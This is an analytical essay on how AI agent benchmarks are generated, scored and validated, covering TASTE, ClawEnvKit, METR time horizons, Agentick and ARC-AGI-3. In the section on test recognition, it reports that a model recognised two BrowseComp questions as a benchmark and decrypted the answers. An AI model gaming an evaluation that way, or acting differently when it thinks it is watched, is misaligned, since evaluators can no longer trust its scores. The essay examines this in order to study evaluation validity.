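A generator can also make tasks more varied by choosing combinations that human writers overlook. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) does this for τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agent has tools for actions such as looking up a booking or changing a flight, while another language model plays the customer. The grader compares the final state of the database with the one a correct sequence of tool calls would produce.

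People usually write such a task by inventing a story and then working out which tools it requires. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench have only 30 different correct sequences. Keren and colleagues reversed the process. Their method, called TASTE, has four steps:

1. Sample valid tool sequences. A simple statistical model picks each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model judges whether the whole sequence could arise in a realistic request, and the sampler adjusts its choices accordingly over 3,000 rounds.
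2. Cluster the sequences. From 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls, the program forms as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks and takes the most central sequence from each.
3. Turn each sequence into a task. A language model writes the customer's story and the database records. A program checks that the correct calls run, and an agent with incomplete hints then tries to solve the task.
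4. Raise the difficulty. A language model makes the customer vaguer or more demanding and adds misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. The correct sequence stays the same.

The sampler in the first step keeps separate counts for sequences that the judge accepted and rejected. Ignoring some technical settings, it weights each possible next tool by

share in accepted sequences / share in rejected sequences

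Suppose the last two calls looked up a booking and cancelled it. If "send a certificate" comes next in 20% of accepted sequences and 5% of rejected ones, its weight is 20/5, or 4. If "change the flight" comes next in 2% of accepted sequences and 20% of rejected ones, its weight is 0.1, so the sampler picks it 40 times less often than the certificate. In the airline domain, this training raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7% with random picks to 86.7%.

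The program groups the sequences by counting the changes that turn one into another. Replacing one search tool with another counts as 0.33, while replacing a tool that reads the database with one that writes to it counts as 1. Two sequences that differ only in the kind of flight search therefore tend to end up in the same group, and only one of them becomes a task.

The new benchmark has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate. Keren and colleagues report that it more than doubles the number of unique tool combinations. In the airline domain, the number of different pairs of consecutive tools rose from 20 to 133, but much of this increase comes from longer sequences. The average correct sequence grew from 2.8 to 11.4 calls, so there are about five times as many pairs in total. The share of different pairs rose only from 20% to 26%, and in retail it fell from 15% to 12%. Longer patterns are better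 evidence of variety. In the airline domain, the share of different triples rose from 32% to 71%, and all 50 tasks now have different sequences.

The tasks also became harder. The paper's headline result is that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, but this range mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that the model solved in all three of three attempts, and on the original tasks that figure was 0.68. These are the success rates for single attempts, with GPT-5.2 as the customer:

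| Domain | Original tasks | TASTE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Retail | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The drop is still large, but it seems to come more from difficult customers and misleading records than from new tool combinations. Keren and colleagues also tried the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Before the fourth step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 86% of the new tasks and 87.5% of a sample of the original ones, and Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better on the new tasks. After that step, their scores fell to 56% and 50%. These are single runs on 50 new and 24 original tasks, but they suggest that a benchmark can cover many more combinations without becoming harder.

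TASTE's airline tasks cover airline customer service more evenly than the original benchmark does. They don't cover other kinds of work, because they all use the original's tools and company rules.

### Environments from a description

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents such as OpenClaw, which handle email, calendars and similar services for a user. It can cover new areas because it starts from a request in ordinary language, such as a request for ten email tasks of medium difficulty.

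A language model first splits the request into actions the agent must take, objects the environment must contain and constraints the agent must respect. A second module writes the task, fills simulated services with data and sets the scoring rules. If the request needs a service that doesn't exist yet, the module builds a simulated version and asks the user to confirm it. A third module checks that the task includes every part of the request and that an agent could solve it. The system retries a failed task up to three times before discarding it.

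Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments in 18 hours for about $80. They compare these with Claw-Eval, a human-written set of 104 tasks that they estimate took 208 hours to write. The generated set has ten times as many tasks but uses only 15 services, compared with 19 in Claw-Eval, so its size is misleading as a sign of coverage.

Li and colleagues also generated a smaller set of 104 tasks and report that scores on it differ from those on the full set by less than 2%. Some gaps in their results are larger, though. MiniMax M2.5, for example, scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the small one. Even perfect agreement would show only that the small set is a good sample of the generator's output, not that the generator covers the tasks people would have written.

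A benchmark can also include an ability in its score without measuring it. ClawEnvKit makes a quarter of the calls to its services fail at random, and recovering from these errors counts for up to a fifth of an agent's score. Every model got full marks for recovery, so this part of the score doesn't distinguish between them.

### When a language model writes the tasks

A conventional generator can only combine the objects and rules its programmer gave it. A language model can invent a new situation for each task, but it may repeat ideas. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline tool sequences and compared them with 100 sequences of the same lengths from their sampler. The model produced 56 different sequences and the sampler produced 68. The sampler's longer patterns were also much more varied, although the model used the individual tools slightly more evenly. Nobody checked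 whether the sequences in this comparison were plausible.

People can add requirements that a task-generating model leaves out. In *BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), several copies of GPT-4o planned benchmarks, wrote the tasks and checked them, while human developers edited the results. In one benchmark, a model must find a meeting time that suits several people. GPT-4o proposed many of the parameters, including the number of participants and days. The developers added the rule that some meetings must take the first available slot, and every model tested did poorly on tasks with this rule.

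The writing model can also make mistakes that a fixed program wouldn't. In a second benchmark, which asks for long texts meeting many conditions, 27% of the draft tasks failed the feasibility check, often because GPT-4o had written contradictory conditions. Butt and colleagues removed tasks that failed any check, but another model did the feasibility check and agreed with human reviewers in only 76% of cases.

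Butt and colleagues also warn that a model may write tasks that are too easy for models like itself. The TASTE results are some evidence against this, at least when the process includes a step that raises difficulty. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the basic tasks and a larger Gemini model made them harder, but Gemini-3-Flash had no visible advantage on the results. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.72 on the original airline tasks. On the new ones, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64.

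The tasks also become harder to reproduce, because the schema now includes a prompt and a specific model version. If the provider changes or withdraws that version, the same seed may no longer produce the same task, so the evaluator has to save the finished tasks.

Designing a whole evaluation seems much harder for models than writing tasks within one. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

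### How different is different enough?

The ARC Prize Foundation's novelty test, which compares one program that solves two environments with two separate solutions, is one way to count kinds of task instead of instances. If A and B are the lengths of the separate solutions and J is the length of the joint one, the environments fail when

J ≤ (A + B) / 2

Taken literally, this test is quite lenient. If A and B are the lengths of the shortest solutions, J is at least as large as the larger of the two, because a program that solves both environments can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either. J can equal half their sum only if A equals B and one program of that length solves both environments. Two environments whose solutions have 100 lines each and share 80 of them would pass easily, because the joint program has 120 lines and the limit is 100.

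Real solutions are rarely the shortest possible, so the test may catch more cases in practice. Alongside the test, the Foundation prohibits environments that only scale up one mechanic and requires later levels to combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

A generator could also combine mechanics. Choosing three from a set of ten would give 120 kinds of game, but an agent that had mastered the ten mechanics and how they interact could probably play all 120. In the variance formula, these games would count as far fewer than 120 independent families.

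The test would be more useful for comparing families than for comparing instances of one family, because those instances would usually fail it. Agentick has a reference program for each of its 37 families, so an evaluator could look for pairs of families that one short program can solve. This would be a better measure of the benchmark's variety than its number of categories (six) or episodes (3,700).

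Adding variety to a hand-built benchmark takes a lot of work because people have to come up with the ideas. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that thinking of new environments was often harder than building them. A generator automates the building, but its designers still have to think of new rules.

### Control over difficulty

Generators have a clear advantage in controlling difficulty. An evaluator can change one parameter, keep the rest of the task the same, and find the point where an agent begins to fail. If models later solve every task, the evaluator can increase the difficulty without building a new benchmark.

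Butt and colleagues measured the difficulty of tasks in their meeting benchmark by how few of the possible time slots met every condition. GPT-4o's success rate fell steadily as suitable slots became rarer. The models they tested also did worse when tasks involved more participants or days. Most tasks in an earlier scheduling benchmark had only two participants and one day, so their generator covered situations that benchmark had largely missed.

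The difficulty settings worked less well in PARAMETR-Bench, the generated set of scientific data tasks. Both models in the difficulty test scored lowest on hard, but better on medium than on easy. The builder suggests that tasks difficult for people may not be difficult for models. Harder settings also have larger datasets, so one mistake affects a smaller share of the answers and loses fewer points.

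Chance could also explain the wrong order, because each model attempted only eight instances at each level. If scores vary between instances with a standard deviation of 0.25, as assumed above, the difference between two levels has a standard error of about 12 points for each model. The wrong order is a reason to test the settings on models before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that the settings failed.

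Hand-built tasks have a similar problem when evaluators measure difficulty by how long people take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

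A reliable difficulty setting may still only produce harder tasks that test the same abilities. In a key-and-door task, a larger room makes the route longer, but the agent can find it with the same search. If the key to one door lies behind another, the agent also has to work out the order in which to open them. Both changes make the task harder, but only the second requires a new kind of planning, so evaluators should report which parameter they changed as well as the level of difficulty.

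### The shortage of long tasks

Both kinds of benchmark have few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person at least eight hours, twice as many as before, and only five would take 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Measuring them is expensive, since attempting all 31 once would take at least 248 hours of skilled work in total.

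The short tasks can't make up for this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that 82 of the 228 tasks take people less than four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of these. Another easy success reveals almost nothing about such a model's limits, because in the usual statistical model the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time. The 82 tasks together therefore give about as much information as six tasks that the model solves half the time.

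METR has since extended its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work.

A generator can make a task longer at almost no cost by joining short tasks together, but the result may not be a long task in the intended sense. Suppose an agent solves 95% of single rooms and has to get through 20 in a row. If the rooms have nothing to do with each other, its chance of finishing is

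0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The low score measures how reliable the agent is, which matters in practice, but not whether the agent can, on the first day of a project, make a plan that will still work on the tenth.

In one retail task from TASTE, for example, the customer makes 14 small requests, such as changing an address, cancelling an order and calculating the price of three items. The customer also asks for the list of product categories three times. Most of the requests have little to do with one another, so the only difficulty that builds up over the conversation is keeping track of everything. Success rates are 13 to 20 points lower on TASTE tasks with long sequences than on those with short ones, but this could simply be because the agent has more chances to make a mistake.

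A better chain would make later steps depend on earlier choices. In a building with 20 rooms, for example, the agent could carry only two keys at a time, and a key from the third room might open a door in the seventeenth. The agent would have to decide early which keys to keep. A generator can make such buildings and check them with a solver, although the solver's search takes longer as the rooms become more connected.

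An evaluator could measure how much difficulty these connections add by testing the agent on the same 20 rooms with and without links between them. Suppose the agent finishes 33% of the unconnected chains and 12% of the connected ones. The unconnected result would be close to the 36% expected from its performance on single rooms, so length alone would add little difficulty. The 21-point drop between the two versions would come from the need to plan across rooms.

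METR's results suggest that its longer tasks aren't just chains of equally hard short ones. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.09. These estimates are uncertain, but one explanation is that some long tasks contain a step the model can't do, while others are long but easy throughout. Chains of similar rooms would miss this variation.

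### Tasks without a parameter

According to PARAMETR-Bench, procedural generation suits tasks with quantities that can be varied, such as the amount of noise or the number of events in a dataset. It is harder to generate tasks in which a scientist has to choose the next experiment or realize that an assumption is wrong.

A generator can test part of this skill if it knows all the possible explanations. Suppose a machine follows one of eight rules, all equally likely, and the agent can run tests to find out which. A test that splits the rules into two groups of four always leaves four possibilities. One that separates a single rule from the other seven leaves an average of

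(7/8) × 7 + (1/8) × 1 = 6.25

The generator can calculate these numbers for every test and give the agent credit for choosing a good test. But a scientist rarely has a complete list of explanations, and the most valuable experiment may be one that shows the list is wrong. The generator can't give credit for an explanation that its designer didn't include.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. This applies equally to generated benchmarks and to hand-built ones with automatic graders, such as SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3. People can write tasks that call for judgement, but someone also has to judge the results. METR's researchers had to score the evaluations that models designed, and generating tasks from a new seed would not have saved them any of that work.

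## Do the scores predict agency outside the benchmark?

People tend to expect an agent that scores well on a benchmark to do well elsewhere. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its name suggests, and predictive validity if its scores forecast performance in other situations.

A test can predict performance on other tasks without measuring the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose scores in the key-and-door rooms forecast how well agents handle customer requests, but only because some models answer in the wrong format in both places. The scores would have predictive validity, but it would be wrong to call them a measure of planning. Conversely, a pure test of planning might predict customer service performance poorly if most failures there come from misreading the request.

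Evaluators can't observe an ability such as planning directly, so they rely on indirect evidence of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They can ask whether an agent could pass without the ability, whether two tests of the same ability rank agents alike, and whether tests of different abilities rank them differently. Agentick's published results are detailed enough for a rough check of this kind.

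### What Agentick's categories measure

An earlier version of Berseth's paper covered 27 combinations of model, training and harness, and over 90,000 episodes. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score, 0.309, on the scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the reference program. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, led in planning and multi-agent tasks.

The current version has 31 configurations and 108,550 episodes, and it has a new leader. Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 250,000 moves by the reference programs:

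| Agent | Navigation | Planning | Reasoning | Memory | Generalization | Multi-agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on Agentick | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.150 | 0.309 |
| PPO | 0.250 | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no extra training | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.228 |

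PPO still beats GPT-5 mini in planning, but its planning score comes from 36 separate networks. Berseth trained one network for each family at each difficulty level, 148 in all, so each of the 36 had two million steps of practice on one kind of puzzle at one level. Their score shows that PPO can learn these puzzles to some extent, but it is no evidence that any of the networks could plan its way through a puzzle it hadn't practised.

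The trained Qwen model is a single agent, but its lead in planning is also hard to interpret. Each training example paired a grid with the reference program's next move, without any reasoning. The programs had done the planning, and the model learned to predict their moves. It may have learned to look ahead, or it may have learned many reactions that work in grids like these, and the score would be the same either way.

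The effect of the harness supports the same conclusion. One of Agentick's two built-in harnesses prompts the model only for a move, and the other prompts it to write two to four sentences of reasoning first. Prompting for reasoning multiplied the untrained Qwen models' scores by 3 to 10. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, rose from 0.023 to 0.228. After training, the same model scored 0.447 without written reasoning and 0.444 with it. So an agent can score high without writing out its reasoning, and it may score low only because the harness didn't prompt it to reason.

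Training helped least on tasks where the rules change. The trained model scored 0.345 higher than the untrained model in navigation and 0.244 higher in planning, but only 0.023 higher in generalization, which includes mazes that shift during play and tasks where the agent must infer the rules from demonstrations. Generalization has only three task families, so this could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the model had mostly learned how to behave under familiar rules. Berseth reports no results for the trained model outside Agentick.

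A more basic problem with the memory category is that both harnesses show a language model only the current observation, so it can't remember anything it saw on earlier moves. GPT-5 mini nevertheless scored 0.348 on memory, higher than it scored on planning. That score didn't come from recalling earlier observations, unless the grid itself records them. In one of the four memory families, the agent has to ignore nearby decoys and head for a distant goal, which may need little memory.

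Planning and reasoning scores rank the agents almost identically, though the two ought to be different abilities. Across the ten configurations with published category scores, the correlation between them is 0.96, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. It stays at 0.96 without the two trained Qwen models. Either the two categories draw on much the same ability, or something else drives both scores, such as how well a model reads the grid.

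Within planning, by contrast, scores can differ widely between task families. Berseth tested three commercial models at the hard level, and all three solved at least 96% of the episodes in a family about combining tools. In a family about managing energy supplies, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 76% and GPT-5 mini 12%. A single planning score hides this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing between the two models.

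All three models scored zero on five of the reasoning families. Berseth suggests that prompting alone can't produce systematic search, but the test doesn't support such a broad conclusion because it used the cheaper models in their ranges, gave them no memory of their earlier moves, and limited each to 100 tokens for thinking and answering.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC-AGI-3 makes no attempt to score its four components of agency separately. It has one measure, the squared ratio of human to agent actions, with a cap. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the agent's count. Then

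level score = (the smaller of h/a and 1.15)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Agent's actions | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25, capped at 1.15 | 132% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

*ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the cap as well. The cap limits the effect of any one level on the total. Without it, an agent could find a way to finish in two actions a level that takes people 20, and that level's score would outweigh all the others. The Foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person.

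The last row, which is the Foundation's own example, can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, the Foundation stops an agent after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score above zero for a level is 4%. An agent that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and fails the fourth, which ends its progress. Its score for the game is

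(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%. Without this cap, an agent that beat the baseline by a wide margin on those three levels would score 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The baseline comes from the ten members of the public who tried each game. For each level, the Foundation ranks only those who completed it by number of actions and uses the player just below the middle, for example the third of four. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player, and the claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten solved each one.

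The average person must score well below 100%, since about half of the players who complete a level are slower than the baseline, and players who fail a level earn nothing for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but 48% fits the scoring rules better than the human score of "over 90%" that Alberto gives in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* without citing a source.

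The Foundation has changed these rules once. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players, and an agent got no extra credit for beating it. The newer baseline is easier to match. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the new baseline is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions now scores 25% instead of 16% for the same play.

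### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

These are the main steps on the semi-private set, the 55 games that the Foundation uses to test commercial models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), provider's harness | 99.9% |

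The scores aren't strictly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation rewrote its prompt when it tested that model, explicitly inviting it to carry notes between turns. The Foundation didn't retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000. The effort settings also differ. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test that model at its second-highest setting. But a change of prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to over 60%.

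ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model keep the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

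With the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Frontier models that work out a game's mechanics generally play it about as efficiently as a person. Much of the rise in scores therefore reflects how many games the models work out, more than how efficiently they play them. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

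### Why the scores rose

Context management, or what the harness lets the model remember, has the best evidence because researchers can change the harness while keeping the model the same. OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each game frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation can hold at most 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of one public game, so an agent would lose the earliest frames before finishing the level.

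When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that comparison is unsound because the public games are easier. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

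It isn't clear which harness gives the more accurate measure. It is strange to test planning with an agent that loses its plan after every move, and developers don't deploy their models that way. But the standard harness does let a model write down what it needs, and knowing what to write down may be part of agency. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts settings that are available to all users and weren't developed for the benchmark. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers. ARC Prize now reports both results.

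Context management can't be the whole explanation, since scores also rose on the standard harness. Newer models may take better notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented a shorthand for each game. For instance, one line recorded the lengths of several moving parts, and another recorded the order in which to change them. If better notes explain the rise, the models themselves have improved, but at something narrower than agency as a whole.

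Developers may also have prepared their models for ARC-AGI-3's format. Opus 5 was the test case because Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with its results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

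Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on an unusual game may be an isolated regression, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. This is a good objection to drawing strong conclusions from single games. The smaller overall gain on Witness is better evidence, but it is also hard to interpret, because 10 points on one benchmark may not represent the same improvement as 10 points on the other.

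ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's result to better reasoning. The model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and it turned some tasks into algebra, which the staff hadn't seen a model do. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practice on copies of the public games should help less than it did with the earlier ARC puzzles. This evidence makes general progress plausible, but behaviour inside the games can't show whether the progress extends beyond them.

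All three explanations are probably partly right. The harness experiments show that context management has a large effect. The evidence for preparation is circumstantial, and showing general progress would require results from tests that developers had no reason to target.

A perfect score on the public games is even weaker evidence of agency outside the benchmark. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol play them as a coding agent that could write and run programs. It completed every level, and in one version it used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov claims only "public-set saturation" and notes that the model is newer than the games.

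### Correlations with other tasks

The natural way to test predictive validity is to give many agents both the benchmark and some real work, then calculate how closely the results agree. No published study seems to do this for Agentick, ARC-AGI-3 or a similar set of simple worlds. There are only a handful of comparisons with other benchmarks.

Scores on the earlier ARC puzzles predicted ARC-AGI-3 scores poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 90% or more on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3. This is partly because scores on the older benchmarks were already near the maximum, which left little room for strong models to differ. The harness may also have lowered Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

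Astra has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but trails two other models on a broader index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 points, Claude Opus 5.5 58 and Astra 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. The article gives no ARC-AGI-3 scores for the other two models, so they may do just as well in the games. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable professional tasks.

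Even a proper correlation study could mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Here are invented scores for six models from three generations:

| Generation | Model | Key-and-door rooms | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | D | 55 | 40 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 75 |
| 3 | F | 85 | 70 |

The 0.98 correlation between the room and office scores mostly shows that both went up over time. Within each generation, the model that does better in the rooms does worse in the office, so a company that relied on the room scores to choose between E and F would pick the wrong one.

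An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing models of about the same age, but then there would be few of them. For a correlation r measured on n models, the usual 95% range comes from calculating

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

and converting both ends back into correlations. With r = 0.5 and ten models, the range runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The benchmark could be useless or very informative. With 50 models the range narrows to between 0.26 and 0.68, but no single generation has 50 independent frontier models. Variants of the same model with different harnesses would raise the number without adding as much information.

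The correlation would also describe only the agents in the study. In Meta's Sokoban experiment, practice raised scores on the puzzle but lowered them in other environments, which shows how a developer can break the correlation by training on the task. An evaluator who found a strong correlation among models that hadn't trained on the schema couldn't assume that it would hold after developers trained on it.

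### Do models recognise the test?

A score can also fail to predict behaviour because the agent knows it is being tested. Agentick's launch post shows that the prompt explicitly describes the model as "playing grid-world tasks in the Agentick benchmark". ARC-AGI-3's prompt is almost as explicit, since it calls the task a game.

This openness does little harm when measuring what an agent can do at its best, but it matters more when predicting what the agent would choose to do. In a game, an agent loses nothing by trying a lever to see what happens, and ARC-AGI-3 depends on that kind of exploration. The same habit could be disastrous in a company's database. A high score for exploration in a game therefore doesn't predict how careful the agent will be when its actions have real consequences.

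Models can also recognise a test without help. In two of the 11 BrowseComp problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in unintended ways, the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers. This is clear evidence that a model acted differently because it thought it was being tested, though there are only two cases. People wrote the BrowseComp questions, so models can recognise human-written tests as well as artificial worlds.

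A generator would make it easy to test whether an agent behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real. An evaluator could generate two thousand rooms from the same settings, then describe half of them to the agent as a benchmark and half as a warehouse with real stock, where broken items cost money. If the agent believed the warehouse story and took more shortcuts in one version, the difference would come from its beliefs about the situation. No such result is available for Agentick or ARC-AGI-3.

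### Simple worlds or realistic tasks?

The best argument for simple worlds is that a failure in them has few possible causes. If an agent in the key-and-door room ignores the key and walks towards the exit, the cause can't be a misread airline refund policy or a forgotten programming library, because the room contains neither. An evaluator can add a second door and see what changes. Success is also easier to interpret. A model can solve a Django task because it remembers the fix, whereas ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would be of little use.

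Simple worlds also allow comparisons that would be very difficult with real work. Agentick can present the same room as a grid of characters or as a description in English. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with the description, so about a fifth of the score depended on the format. This difference is a reason for caution about the benchmark's own planning scores, and hand-built office tasks would be unlikely to reveal it.

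Realistic tasks, however, contain ambiguity, which often causes agents to fail. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear out old customer records. The agent has to decide what counts as old, notice that the legal department may need some of the records, and perhaps ask before deleting anything. In the key-and-door room, the agent has nobody to ask and nothing to misunderstand. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, but each game has one correct goal and confirms it when the agent completes a level. The manager, by contrast, may not know exactly what she wants until she sees what the agent has done.

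The designers accept much of this criticism. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as having "a tightly bounded scope and format", with mechanics that always work the same way and goals fixed in advance. ARC Prize also says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. Berseth lists open-ended settings, continual learning and extended work with tools among the things Agentick leaves out.

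Realism doesn't guarantee validity either. SWE-bench Verified used real bug reports, which are vague. The test that required a function called `get_annotation` made that vagueness a flaw in the benchmark, because the agent could neither ask what name the programmers wanted nor get credit for choosing another sensible one. A realistic task measures how an agent handles ambiguity only if the grader accepts every reasonable way of handling it, and that usually requires a person who understands the work.

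Testing an agent on a carefully graded sample of a particular job is probably the better way to predict how it will do that job, because this requires the fewest assumptions about what carries over. Simple worlds are better for finding out why an agent fails. If an agent deletes the wrong customer records, an evaluator can build small tasks that separate the possible causes, such as losing track of an instruction or acting before checking. If the agent passes all of these tasks but still deletes the wrong records, the cause is something the tasks left out.

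## How much should an evaluator publish?

An evaluator must decide how much of a test to publish: only the format, the schema as well, the generator's code too, or everything including the test seeds. Each further disclosure makes the results easier to check but also makes the test easier to prepare for. The evaluator can also publish some parts later, or publish one set of rules and withhold another.

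### The case for openness

If a test is public, other people can repeat it, as they can with Agentick's official episodes. They can also look for faults in it, as Zhu and colleagues did with τ-bench.

Experiments in simple environments are also easy to repeat. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that people with little computing power can easily reproduce the basic results on Procgen's generated games.

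Publishing a test's rules to all developers is fairer than sharing them with a few, but richer developers still have an advantage. A company with two employees can read the same rules as OpenAI but can't afford to train on as many practice tasks.

### The case for secrecy

METR used to pay outsiders to write tasks for testing agents. *Bounty*, its original call for tasks, asks contributors in capital letters to keep instructions and solutions off the public web. Later instructions also told them to keep their files private, switch off ChatGPT's chat history, and avoid other AI assistants unless they could be sure the provider wouldn't train on their data. Otherwise, a contributor who asked a chatbot for help with a task could leak it by accident.

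METR also wanted tasks that would be hard for models to memorize. In its criteria for contributors, METR suggests asking for an interpreter for a new and obscure programming language instead of one for Python. Python's own code is public, so models have probably trained on it. A new language changes the rules of the task, so it prevents more memorization than a new seed would.

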